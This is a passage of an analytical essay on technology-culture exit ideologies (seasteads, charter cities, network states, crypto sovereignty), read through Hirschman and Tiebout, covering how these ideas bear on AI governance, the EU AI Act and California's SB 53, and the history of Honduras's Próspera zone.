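# Exit ideologies in technology culture and their influence on AI governance preferences

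## Exit, voice and the rules that apply to AI companies

Exit ideology is the belief that leaving existing states, or building alternatives to them, is a better route to good government than reforming them. Since the late 2000s, people in the technology industry have acted on it through permanent settlements at sea (seasteads), new cities with their own laws inside a host country (charter cities), online communities that hope to acquire land and diplomatic recognition (network states), and digital money that governments cannot easily seize. In *Chasing Utopia, Startup Style*, a survey of the movement for the magazine Noema, Lynch calls such ventures "political exit projects". The backers she names include Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and Balaji Srinivasan, the investor who wrote *The Network State*.

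AI governance means the laws, standards and company practices that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. Exit ideologies are relevant to it because some backers of exit projects also invest in AI companies or run them, and because the few firms that train the most capable models could in principle choose where to operate. Someone who thinks leaving a state is better than reforming it might oppose AI regulation, ask for zones exempt from it, or plan to move to avoid it. But regulation also costs companies money, so a shareholder in an AI company could want the same things without having a view about the future of the state.

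### Leaving and complaining

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who examined in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse. Exit means leaving, as customers do when they switch brands, while voice means staying and trying to change things through complaints, votes, protest or lobbying. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work.

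Hirschman made two claims about how exit and voice interact, and they are in tension. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who leave first are often those who care most about quality and would have complained loudest. His example was the Nigerian railway. Once lorries offered an alternative, the most demanding shippers sent their freight by road. The railway lost the customers who would have pressed it to improve, and public money covered the lost revenue, so its managers felt little pressure from either complaints or lost business. But a credible threat to leave can strengthen voice, since managers have a reason to listen to a complainant who might go. The effect depends largely on whether people leave or only keep the option to. An AI company that warns a legislature it will leave if a bill passes is using voice backed by the threat of exit, and it has less to bargain with once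 it has left.

Hirschman thought the taste for leaving had deep roots in the United States, which emigrants founded and settlers extended westward. "The ideology of exit has been powerful in America", he wrote, decades before anyone proposed a network state. He also noticed that the people who moved on mostly lost interest in the places they had left and were not trying to reform them from outside. Taken strictly, then, a belief in exit should make a person rather indifferent to the laws of the old country. If an investor funds a new city abroad and also lobbies Congress, the belief explains the funding much better than the lobbying.

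Money can leave a country more easily than people can. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) discussed the eighteenth-century writers who first noticed this and mostly welcomed it. Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move wealth across borders unseen, because it made sudden seizures by a ruler pointless. Adam Smith pointed out that capital, unlike land, can be taken out of a country that taxes its owner too harshly. Hirschman took a much darker view of modern capital flight, because owners often move their money, or threaten to, when a government proposes to tax the privileges of the rich or spread the gains of growth, which makes reform more expensive and sometimes stops it.

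Both accounts can be true, because the ability to leave lets people escape bad rules and also undermine good ones. Much of the disagreement about AI companies that can relocate is about whether the rules they might escape are worth having.

States also respond when people leave. Hirschman compared Ireland, which responded to heavy emigration in the 1950s with a national plan to develop the economy, with East Germany, which built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A government that fears losing AI developers can similarly make staying more attractive or leaving less useful.

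### When moving improves government

Advocates of exit also need to argue that movement improves governments as well as letting the movers escape. The standard economic argument for this is older than Hirschman's book. Tiebout (1956) made it in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, in response to the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson. They had argued that no market-like mechanism could show a government how much people want of a public good, such as national defence, which everyone enjoys together, because a rational person will understate his wish for it and hope that others pay.

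Tiebout replied that people reveal which local services they want by moving or staying put, just as shoppers reveal what they want by what they buy. A parent picks a town that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer picks one with a municipal course. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each resident can get to the package of services he would choose. In the model, towns don't have to study what their residents want, because people sort themselves among the packages on offer.

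Tiebout himself called the model "extreme", and he was careful to list what it needs:

- Residents can move freely, and they go wherever their preferences are best met.
- They know what every town taxes and spends, and they react to the differences.
- They have many towns to choose from.
- Jobs do not tie anyone to a place. Tiebout suggested imagining that everybody lives on dividends.
- No town's services help or harm the people of another town.

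Two further assumptions concern size. Each package of services has an ideal population because some resource is in fixed supply (his example is a beach that suits a town of 13,000), and towns below that number try to attract residents while towns above it try to shrink. He also considered a version with an unlimited number of towns, in which everyone gets exactly what they want. He set it aside as unrealistic, partly because it risks "making each person his own municipal government", an outcome that some later technologists would treat as a goal.

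Hirschman objected that rich people can vote with their feet far more easily than poor people, and that racial discrimination made this inequality worse in American cities. People in the exit movement knew his work. *Hirschman on the History of Exit* (2011), a post on Thousand Nations, a blog about competition between governments, quoted his sketch of a world in which each country offers a different mix of public goods and few people want to leave. The post conceded that Hirschman thought such a world too beautiful to be real.

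No real system of towns meets Tiebout's conditions. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) treats this as beside the point because the useful question is when household mobility disciplines governments enough to matter. AI developers come closer to meeting some of the conditions than others. Large companies can afford lawyers who know the rules everywhere, so full information is a reasonable approximation. Free movement is a worse one, since a developer needs specialised staff, a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of scarce chips, and few places offer all of these.

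The assumption about spillovers looks weakest. Suppose a lightly regulated developer releases a model that helps criminals attack hospitals abroad. The host government collects the developer's taxes while foreigners bear the harm, so competition between governments will reward more leniency than all of them together would choose. A defender of exit can fairly reply that strict rules spill over too, since a law in one large market can shape products that people everywhere use. That is a reason to doubt that strict governments have chosen the right rules, but it doesn't support the assumption, because it is another example of a spillover.

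### What technologists expected states to lose

In Tiebout's model, people had to move house to leave a community. From the late 1980s, a few writers close to the computer industry argued that networks would let people leave without moving.

Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, circulated *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988 and read it in 1992 at the founding meeting of the Cypherpunks, a group that promoted privacy through encryption. May (1992) predicted that people would soon trade and make contracts over encrypted networks without knowing each other's legal names. He expected states to lose much of their power to tax and control economic dealings, and their secrets to reach open markets. He granted that many official worries were valid and expected markets in stolen material and even in assassination, but he thought none of this would stop the technology.

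John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a claim about authority more than about tax. He wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in Davos in February 1996, angry at a new American telecommunications law that punished indecent speech online. He told governments that they had no sovereignty over the network and no means of enforcement that its users need fear (Barlow, 1996). He conceded that they would go on ruling people's bodies. That was a large concession, because governments could still act against the people who run websites, and against their offices and bank accounts. Twenty years later, *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*, published in Quartz, expressed amazement at how much writers like Barlow had foreseen and how wrong they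 had been about the rest.

The most detailed forecast came from James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of The Times of London. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), they argued that skilled people would soon earn their living online from anywhere, so governments that taxed them too heavily would drive them away. They expected the capacity to tax to fall by 50 to 70 percent, large-scale redistribution to collapse, and small jurisdictions to do better than big ones. They also predicted that the nation-state would not survive in its present form. Nearly thirty years later, tax revenue in the rich democracies has not fallen nearly that much. The book has still had influential readers. Torenberg, in an investor's essay titled *The Sovereign Individual Investment Thesis*, ranks it among the books that most shaped Thiel's worldview and credits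 Srinivasan with recommending it to him.

All these writers placed their hopes in things with no fixed location, such as messages, speech and digital money. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models of its time, is only partly mobile. The weights of a finished model (the numbers that training produces) fit on a few drives and can cross a border in minutes, like Smith's capital, but the data centre that produced them is much harder to move, like his land.

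### The rules in December 2026

Three bodies of law matter most to a frontier developer based in the United States.

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers for breaches, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Separate duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, start later.

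California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release such a model. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

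No general federal statute governs the training or release of frontier models. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report very large training runs. In December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, and whether Congress should do so (preemption) remains disputed. Export controls on advanced chips do bind companies nationally, as do older laws on consumer protection and fraud.

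What a company would have to move to avoid a rule depends on what the rule applies to, though people often talk about "leaving" regulation as a single act.

Much of the AI Act applies to companies that sell in Europe, wherever their headquarters or servers are. A company can avoid these rules only by giving up its European customers, so it has a reason to withhold a product from that market but almost no reason to relocate. This leaves a gap, because a developer that keeps its best model for its own research isn't selling it. SB 53 is unusual in addressing that case at all.

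A rule attached to training works differently. If a country required a licence before any very large training run, a company could train abroad and bring back the finished model, unless the law also covered the sale. Neither the EU nor California requires such a licence. Both use the amount of training computation to decide which developers have heavier duties, but this does not control where they train. Copyright law comes closer to a rule on where training happens, since copying works to train a model may be lawful in one country and an infringement in another.

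Data centres are also subject to rules on planning permission, power connections, water, noise and local taxes, and export controls determine which countries may receive the chips. These rules give a company a reason to build elsewhere without moving its staff. The choice is hard to reverse once the data centre is built.

A company's place of incorporation is the easiest thing for it to move, and moving it usually changes the least. Where a company is incorporated determines what its directors owe to shareholders, who can sue them, and some of its taxes. A company can reincorporate elsewhere with a shareholder vote and some paperwork. It would still owe the EU its documentation, and as long as it offered models to Californians, it would have trouble arguing that SB 53 no longer applied.

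### Telling belief from interest

Companies in most industries want fewer rules, one national set of rules instead of fifty state ones, and low taxes, and business interest is enough to explain why. So when someone who backs seasteads also opposes an AI safety bill, that is weak evidence that one caused the other. Shared investments are even weaker evidence, because rich technology investors put money into many things.

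Better evidence would come from cases where people's beliefs and financial interests conflict. The clearest case would be someone taking a position that costs them money, such as an investor supporting a zone or a jurisdictional split that would hurt the AI companies in their portfolio. Comparing investors with similar stakes in AI could also help. If they took different positions, and those with a record of backing exit projects consistently favored one side, financial interest alone would not explain the pattern.

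Federal preemption of state AI laws is an unusually clear test of whether someone sincerely believes in competition between jurisdictions. Tiebout's argument depends on many governments having different rules, so a sincere believer should want California and Texas to keep different rules, even when he dislikes California's. A company that sells nationwide would rather have a single light federal standard. Someone who praises competition between jurisdictions and then asks Congress to forbid states to compete on AI is following his business interest, or perhaps a more general dislike of regulation.

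Many libertarians want a smaller state but do not want to leave it, and their views on AI rules would look much the same as those of people who believe in exit. Better evidence for the influence of exit beliefs would be positions that ordinary libertarianism does not explain, such as preferring a new jurisdiction to lighter laws at home, or accepting strict rules in one place provided that other places stay free to differ.

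It also matters when someone adopted a belief. Hirschman argued that owners of capital in the largest and most powerful countries feel that they have nowhere else to go. They therefore turn to voice and try to influence public opinion and policy, and an ideology defending capitalism develops alongside that effort. If he was right, people with a great deal at stake in American AI policy, and no realistic way to leave, may adopt whatever philosophy suits their position. A conviction that someone published years before owning any AI shares is less open to this suspicion than one they first expressed when they invested. Private records from the time of a decision, such as emails or board papers about where to build or which bill to fight, would be stronger evidence than either.

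## How seasteads, charter cities, network states and crypto sovereignty are meant to work

All four designs aim to make it easier to leave a government or start one. They differ in how they are meant to limit interference from existing states. Seasteads rely on open water, charter cities on an agreement with a host country, network states on the size of their membership, and crypto sovereignty on encryption.

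### Seasteads

Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with backing from Thiel. He had first modelled government as an industry in an online essay, *Dynamic Geography* (2002), and gave the best-known version of his argument in *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009), written for Cato Unbound, a libertarian forum. In his model, countries are firms that sell services to citizens and face very little competition. Existing states hold all the land, so anyone who wants to start a new one has to win a war, an election or a revolution. Citizens also can't easily switch countries, because emigrating is expensive and painful and requires another country's permission. Friedman thought that any firm with that much protection would exploit its customers, and that governments did.

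He concluded that political campaigning, including much of his own, was close to useless. In his view, laws come from institutions, and institutions come from competition among countries, so arguing for a better law is like complaining about a price set by supply and demand. Friedman and Taylor (2012), in *Seasteading*, an article for the economics journal Kyklos, extended this criticism to other advocates of exit. Charter cities and devolution both need the consent of existing governments, but the case for competition assumes that those governments rarely make good reforms, which leaves little reason to expect them to make this one. Friedman and Taylor called this a catch-22 and thought only technology could break it.

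The sea has room for new governments, and building a platform, though expensive, costs much less than fighting a war. Friedman and Taylor expected space on early seasteads to cost about as much as space in a major American city. They did not expect anyone to recognise seasteads as sovereign for some time, and aimed for autonomy in practice.

Water also makes heavy things cheap to move. A family that owned its floating home could "vote with their houses" by towing it to another jurisdiction. This answers an objection that the economist Bryan Caplan had raised to Tiebout's model. When a town on land raises taxes or neglects its services, house prices fall immediately. An owner who sells takes the loss on the sale, so leaving saves him nothing. A floating house would keep more of its value, because the buyer could take it somewhere better governed. The argument depends on houses being cheap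 to detach and on other jurisdictions letting them dock.

Friedman and Taylor also hoped that bad governments would end more peacefully at sea. In a passage that the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2012) highlighted, they predicted that people would gradually float away from a badly run seastead until it died, so no one would need to overthrow its government.

### Charter cities

Paul Romer, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on growth, proposed charter cities in a series of talks in 2009. He was more concerned with reducing poverty than with personal liberty. *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* (Romer, 2010) is an essay adapted from one of those talks. He argued that poor countries copy technologies fairly easily but struggle to copy rules, such as those on land titles or foreign investment, even when they can see which rules work.

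Romer's example was Stockholm, a rich city where most residents opposed a charge for driving into the centre at busy times. After a seven-month trial, 52 percent voted to keep it. Most cities never hold such a trial. Romer pointed out that a new city could have the charge from its first day, and that many people who would vote against it at home would move there. Letting people opt in removes the need to persuade or coerce everybody at once.

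Romer took Hong Kong and Shenzhen as his models. Many Chinese people moved to Hong Kong to live under the rules Britain had set there, and China later set up Shenzhen nearby with similar market rules. Romer wanted to repeat this by voluntary agreement. In a Q&A for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, he explained that a charter city needs a host country to provide empty land, a source country to provide the people, and a guarantor country to assure everyone that the charter will hold. It needs a guarantor because investors in a port or a power grid take decades to recover their money, and some governments cannot make a believable promise for that long. One country can fill several roles. Brazil might host and guarantee a city for Haitians, while India could fill all three roles itself.

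A charter city has to be built on empty land so that nobody comes under its rules without choosing them. Residents might not vote at first. Romer compared them with green-card holders in the United States, who live under officials whom other people elect. The city's police and courts could answer to voters in a guarantor country such as Australia until the residents were ready to run a democracy of their own. Romer replied to the charge of colonialism that nobody colonises a Haitian family by offering it residence in Vancouver. That is a good answer for the residents, but a weaker one for the host country's other citizens, who may never have agreed to hand over the land and may be unable to vote out their government.

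Later promoters mostly dropped the guarantor, and Romer himself seems to have stopped requiring one, according to an account at Cato Unbound. In a privately governed city, such as Próspera in Honduras, a company drafts rules and runs services, much as Romer wanted a foreign government to do, and makes its money from fees and rising land values. This gives it a strong commercial reason to attract residents, but it answers first to its shareholders. If the host country changes its mind, the company has to rely on contracts and investment treaties instead of a guarantor government. The most important difference is that the officials in Romer's version answer to voters, even if those voters live in another country.

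### Network states

Srinivasan released *The Network State* in July 2022. He set seasteading aside because nobody had made it work at scale, and proposed going "cloud first, land last", starting with people and acquiring territory later. His short definition of a network state is an online community whose members agree closely and can act together, which crowdfunds territory around the world and eventually gains diplomatic recognition from existing states. His longer definition adds a founder, a cryptocurrency, a sense of national consciousness and other requirements.

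Srinivasan's network state begins as a "startup society", which a founder builds around a moral claim that the rest of the world rejects. His examples include a society that bans sugar and one that refuses to follow American drug regulation. Shared conviction is meant to hold the members together when things get difficult. Srinivasan takes this idea from the historian Paul Johnson, who noted that the religious colonies in early America survived better than the commercial ones.

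Next the members learn to act as a group. They buy in bulk, find one another jobs, bargain with companies, meet in person for longer and longer periods, and trade in their own digital currency. The community should then have enough trust and money to start buying property, first flats and houses and later perhaps whole towns. It needs no special status from any government because it is only buying real estate, and the properties can be scattered across many countries.

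The community then publishes a census of its population, income and property on a blockchain, so that outsiders can check its size, and uses the figures to ask a government for recognition. Srinivasan's illustration has 1.7 million members with a combined income of $157 billion and 136 million square metres of property, an area slightly smaller than Liechtenstein. He points out that a fifth of the members of the United Nations have fewer than a million people and more than half have fewer than ten million. His precedent is Bitcoin, which grew for years while officials ignored it, until El Salvador and the Central African Republic made it legal tender.

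The steps before recognition look feasible, because religious orders, co-operatives and clubs already do most of them. Recognition is the weakest part of the plan. Taiwan has about 23 million people, a rich economy and its own army, but only about a dozen states recognise it, because the others do not want to quarrel with China. Governments recognise a state when it suits them, and an audited population figure gives them little reason to. The Bitcoin precedent has also weakened. In 2023 the Central African Republic reversed its decision to adopt bitcoin, and in 2025 El Salvador stopped requiring businesses to accept it after pressure from the International Monetary Fund.

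A network state's property remains subject to existing law unless a government agrees otherwise. In Econlib's *Balaji-land*, a reviewer with a house in Silver Spring, Maryland, wondered how joining a network state would exempt him from county taxes or the rules against opening a shop on a residential street. It would do so only if the county, state and federal governments each agreed. Srinivasan largely accepts this. In the chapter *On Network States*, he says that a startup society could punish a member by freezing a deposit or locking him out of its buildings, but would leave physical crime to the police of the surrounding country. For most of its existence, then, a network state would be a club with a lot of property. Even the economics writer Noah Smith (2025), a friend of Srinivasan's who was on his way to speak at the book's annual conference, called the book "fairly idealistic and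 speculative" in *Network State, or a Network of States?*. He proposed a new version of the Hanseatic League, the medieval alliance of trading cities.

### Crypto sovereignty

Crypto sovereignty requires the least from existing governments, because its supporters want to protect property and agreements with mathematics. In Bitcoin, the simplest case, an owner holds a private key, a long secret number, and uses it to sign a transfer. Thousands of computers around the world keep copies of the same ledger and check that the signature is valid and that the owner has not already spent the coins. Some compete to add the next batch of transfers by doing a great deal of computation, so anyone trying to rewrite the record would have to outpace the rest of the network. Because no bank handles the payment, a court cannot order one to block it.

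Other blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold tokens and release them when a condition is met. A smart contract can return a deposit on a set date, or count votes and pay whoever wins. A blockchain can therefore enforce ownership and transfers of tokens, and agreements that concern only tokens, without help from any state.

An owner's control of cryptocurrency depends on other people continuing to run the same software. In 2016 a thief drained a large investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw in the fund's code, and most users switched to a new version of the ledger that gave the money back. Tokens that stand for dollars in a bank give their owners even less control, because the company that issues them can freeze them when a government asks.

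Land is harder to secure with a public ledger than digital assets are. In *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), the technology founder Jarrad Hope and the philosopher Peter Ludlow describe Mexican notaries whom criminals could bribe or frighten into altering the only record of who owned a house. A public ledger with thousands of copies would make that fraud much harder. But if armed men move into the house, or a court awards it to someone else, the owner still has a valid token and needs a police force to get the house back. The ledger also depends on what programmers call an oracle, a person or device that reports outside facts to it, and those reports can be dishonest or mistaken. Srinivasan's census also relies on outside reports that could be false.

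A blockchain cannot protect anyone's body either. Friedman made this point about crypto-anarchy in 2009, a few months after Bitcoin started, arguing that somebody can still stab a person however well he hides his identity online. An attacker can also threaten the owner of a key until he gives it up. Hardware is exposed in a similar way. If police seize one computer that stores the Bitcoin ledger, the others keep running, but if they seize a data centre, its owner has no duplicate to fall back on.

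Hope and Ludlow are enthusiasts who think nation states are obsolete and that communities organised on blockchains will take over much of their work. Yet they reject a good part of Srinivasan's definition. They see no need for a recognised founder, since Bitcoin's founder disappeared and Bitcoin may have benefited. They consider national consciousness optional and often dangerous. They would let communities buy territory but not require it, and they question why communities should seek diplomatic recognition from existing states. They endorse a cryptocurrency early in their discussion but later decide a community might do without one. Hillis, in *Functional local & network sovereignties*, also wants to move beyond territory and diplomacy.

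Hope and Ludlow imagine a United States that has given up its territory but kept its wealth, its citizens and its leased military bases, to show that a state could manage without land. They say the roughly 1.6 million Americans who live in Mexico would hardly notice. The example assumes this wealth and power, though the United States built both largely by taxing and defending people in one place. Those Americans also still rely on Mexican roads, courts and police. The example does show that a government can do useful things for citizens who live elsewhere, such as negotiating on their behalf or paying their pensions. A landless community with enough money could do the same.

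### The argument they share

The authors disagree about land, founders and the value of recognition, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Governments improve when people can leave them.
2. Most people cannot leave at a reasonable cost, and existing states will not change that by themselves.
3. Technology or a new charter can make leaving cheap enough to matter.
4. People who choose to join a place have consented to its rules.
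5. A place's rules mostly affect the people who live there.
6. So new jurisdictions should be easy to found.

Shenzhen is probably the best evidence that an alternative nearby can improve a government. China tried market rules there, millions of people moved in, and the rules spread. But Shenzhen's administrators answered throughout to the national government, which chose to create the zone and to copy what worked. This supports Romer's view that countries should try out rules in new cities. It is hard to reconcile with Friedman and Taylor's catch-22, because a powerful state loosened its own control without a rival settling offshore. Friedman and Taylor acknowledge that rulers create special zones when they expect to profit, but think the zones will stop well short of threatening the rulers' power. That may be right, but it is a much weaker claim than that governments will not reform.

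A lack of competition may not explain the policies that libertarians dislike. A blogger at Econlib (2009), who liked Friedman's essay, objected that democracies are quite good at giving voters what they ask for. The French wanted a 35-hour working week and got one. If bad policy comes about this way, a new jurisdiction would benefit the minority who want something else, but there is no particular reason to expect France to change its law in response.

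### The cost of moving

*The Problem with Seasteading* (Lee, 2010) argues that people stay put because of jobs, friends and family, and that making buildings movable would not change this. If Lee's apartment building in Manhattan could float, the owners could take it to another state, but they never would, because the tenants pay to live near Manhattan. Lee added that anyone who mainly wants the government to leave them alone can already buy a cabin in Wyoming. Hardly anyone does, and for decades people have moved the other way, into cities with high taxes and many rules.

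Friedman and Taylor cited Lee and conceded the point about households. They replied that some businesses move easily, and that a government competing for them has to govern better for everyone, much as a shop keeps prices down for all its customers because a few compare prices. This works only if the government has to offer everyone the same terms. In practice, governments often give a mobile company its own tax break without lowering anyone else's taxes, so competition helps those who can leave, possibly at everyone else's expense.

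*What do I think about network states?* (2022), a mostly friendly review of Srinivasan's book by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, raises a related worry. Dozens of countries were offering visas to remote workers with good incomes, while most of the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, had nowhere to go. Leaving would be the most humane answer to oppression if somebody would take the people who left, but Buterin saw no solution except ordinary political campaigns for looser immigration laws. Romer's proposal handles this problem better than the other three because he designed it for poor migrants whom rich countries will not admit.

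Leaving an online community can be expensive too. Hope and Ludlow describe a member who has paid into its pension scheme for decades, saved in a currency that nobody outside accepts, and done all his business with other members. He can take any bitcoin he holds himself, but he may not be able to take what he has locked in the community's smart contracts.

### Consent, and founders whom nobody elected

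In a democracy, people have to obey laws they voted against. Srinivasan thinks that a place everyone has chosen to join and can leave at any time has a better claim to be based on consent, however it is governed. He compares it with the Ford Motor Company, where nobody thinks employees are wronged by not being able to elect the chief executive, because they signed a contract and can resign. He admits that this argument is harder to make about a company like Google, which most people cannot fully avoid.

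Buterin thought this admission mattered more than Srinivasan allowed. A founder who runs a small community is fairly harmless, but as it grows, members come to have their friends, work and savings inside it, so the freedom to leave protects them less. Buterin wanted network states to commit in advance to transferring power from the founder to the members. Srinivasan answers that founders need the power to make unpopular decisions, and that dissatisfied members can start their own society. Hope and Ludlow also point to people who never really chose, because they were born into a community, joined out of desperation, or signed before the rules changed.

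The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the most careful defence of the general idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any single society to be best for all of them. The nearest thing to utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found whatever communities they like and nobody can force others to join or stay. The framework would still be free even if a community in it were socialist or very strict about religion. Nozick also thought that nobody could design the best society in advance, so people would have to find out by trying communities and leaving the ones that failed.

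This is very close to what Friedman wants, but Nozick noticed that the real world differs from his own model in several ways. Communities interfere with one another. Finding out what other communities are like takes effort, and some may keep their members ignorant to stop them leaving. Children need to learn what else is available. He therefore kept a central authority to stop communities attacking one another, settle their disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. He identified this framework with the minimal state he had defended earlier in the book.

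Independent seasteads and fully sovereign network states would have no higher authority to enforce the right to leave. Their defenders can reply that a place known for trapping people would soon stop attracting newcomers. That would protect people who have yet to join, but not those already inside. The charter city again looks better than its rivals because its host or guarantor could enforce the right to leave, though it would be much less independent.

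### Harm to people who never joined

Consent can justify risks that members take themselves, but not risks to outsiders, who have not agreed to them and cannot avoid them by moving. Adults who try an unapproved drug in a zone that allows it, for example, bear most of the danger, and everyone else may learn something.

Buterin takes this problem seriously because he likes the idea of many lightly regulated places. He worries about a world where cautious governments all adopt the same rules and nobody can escape their mistakes, and he generally thinks this is a bigger danger than somebody inventing a disastrous technology. For some risks, he thinks investing in defence could limit the harm while preserving the freedom. Scattered jurisdictions would make it nearly impossible to ban dangerous virus research, but better air filtering, early detection and fast vaccine production could still protect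 people. Compulsory liability insurance, which he mentions as a substitute for licences, might deal with smaller harms if victims can identify who is responsible and the insurer can pay.

He made an exception for advanced AI. He wrote that there is no self-defence against a superintelligent and unfriendly AI that kills everyone, and that no insurer could pay for the damage. Lesser harms from AI also cross borders easily, which breaks Tiebout's condition that one town's services don't harm people in another. If ninety-nine jurisdictions restrict a dangerous model and one allows its release, the restrictions may achieve very little. Variety among jurisdictions helps people discover good rules on medicine or traffic, but here it would let the most permissive one decide how safe everyone is.

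Buterin concluded that network states should have more autonomy than today's private communities but not absolute sovereignty, so that countries could still agree to ban things such as autonomous killing machines. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely will object that if a global rule is mistaken, there is nowhere left to try anything else. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous AI is. A person can consistently want both hundreds of new cities with their own rules on drugs, building and tax, and one strict treaty on AI.

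## What happened when the projects were tried

Between 2017 and 2026, promoters tried to build seasteads, charter cities and the beginnings of two network states. None of the projects has become independent of its host country. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has come closest, with buildings, businesses and its own commercial law. But Honduras's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the legislation behind it had never been valid.

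Seasteads made the least progress. The Seasteading Institute decided early on that platforms for the open ocean would cost too much, so it looked for a country with sheltered water. In January 2017 it signed a memorandum with French Polynesia for a group of floating islands in a lagoon, with special rules for the people living on them. Many islanders objected that rich foreigners would get both the lagoon and a tax exemption, and in early 2018 the government announced that the memorandum had lapsed. Others tried without a government's permission. In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American who had made money from bitcoin, and his partner Supranee Thepdet moved into a small floating cabin about 12 nautical miles off Phuket, which they believed lay outside Thai waters. The Thai authorities accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The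 couple fled, and in April the navy towed the cabin away.

### Próspera's legal basis

Honduras tried to set up charter cities with Romer's advice before Próspera existed. In 2011 its Congress created special development regions that would have their own laws. Romer expected a commission to oversee the project, but the government signed an agreement with a private developer without telling the commission, and he withdrew in September 2012. A month later the Supreme Court struck the regions down. Opponents had filed more than fifty constitutional challenges, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history hostile to the zones, and a lawyers' association had accused the president and 126 members of Congress of treason.

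In December 2012, Congress removed the four constitutional judges who had ruled against the regions. The next year it amended the constitution again and passed a new version of the scheme, which allowed zones for employment and economic development, or ZEDEs. The Supreme Court, with the four judges replaced, upheld the ZEDEs in 2014.

National law still governed defence, elections, foreign relations and passports in a ZEDE, but the zone could make many of its other rules. The ZEDE law also protected investors against a change of government. If Honduras repealed it, anyone with a "legal stability agreement" would keep its benefits for at least ten years.

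Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American financier, and his partners formed the company behind Próspera in Delaware in August 2017. On 29 December they applied for a zone on Roatán, where they had rights to buy 188 acres, and the committee in charge of ZEDEs certified it the same day. This chronology comes from the *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), issued in the company's case against Honduras at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, the World Bank's arbitration centre. Próspera's charter provided for its own police, prosecutors and prisons. Disputes would go by default to a private arbitration centre that the company had set up in Texas with several American judges and legal scholars.

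The company later added a site around a port at La Ceiba, on the mainland. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), its main written argument in the arbitration, reports that the company raised more than $166 million and created thousands of jobs. It also estimates that 40 percent of Crawfish Rock, the village next to the Roatán site, depends on the zone. These figures come from a litigant with an interest in showing how much it achieved before Honduras intervened. Few people live in Próspera full time. Most of its registered residents are "e-residents", who can set up a company there while living abroad.

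Some people in Crawfish Rock opposed the zone from early on. The ZEDE law allowed the state to expropriate land for a zone, and villagers had only Próspera's promise that it would never ask for this. Próspera kept to the spirit of Romer's condition about empty land, since it did not impose its rules on the village, but the villagers had no say in whether a private jurisdiction would grow up around them.

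### The repeal and the Supreme Court

Xiomara Castro promised to abolish the zones and won the presidency in November 2021. In April 2022, Congress voted unanimously for two decrees. One repealed the ZEDE law immediately. The other would have removed the zones from the constitution, but it needed a second two-thirds vote in the next session and never got one. For the next two years, the constitution still provided for ZEDEs even though the law governing them had been repealed.

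Próspera continued to operate under its legal stability agreement, which it had signed in March 2021 and amended that November, ten days before the election. Próspera and Honduras dispute how long the agreement protects the company. According to the ICSID decision, the March text runs until January 2064 or until ten years after a repeal, whichever comes first, which would mean 2032. The company claims fifty years. It points to a treaty in which Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors fifty years of stability for the zones, and argues that the ZEDE law and the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic entitle it to the best terms Honduras has given anyone. Honduras denies that the stability agreement binds the state at all.

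On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole ZEDE framework unconstitutional from the beginning, ruling on a challenge that the head of the national university had filed three years earlier. This went much further than the repeal, because a repeal ends a law from a certain date, while the court treated the law as if it had never had any force. The ruling puts in doubt everything that officials had approved under the law since 2013.

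In its memorial, Honduras Próspera accuses Castro's allies of packing the court and notes that the judges acknowledged having no precedent for voiding a law in this way. It also objects that Honduran officials had spent years inviting foreigners to invest. That objection seems fair, because a government that advertises a guarantee at the United Nations, as Honduras did in 2014, should not be able to cancel it without paying by finding a flaw in its own constitution.

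The accusation of court packing is harder to use in the company's favour because Congress had removed four judges before the court first approved the zones. Anyone who read this history before investing in 2017 could have seen that the zones' legality might depend on who had chosen the judges.

The company also cites a 2022 poll in which only 3 percent of Castro's voters gave the ZEDEs as a main reason for their choice. But a voter can oppose the zones and still care more about jobs or corruption. The unanimous vote in Congress is better evidence of opinion, since it included the National Party, which had created the zones.

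### The arbitration

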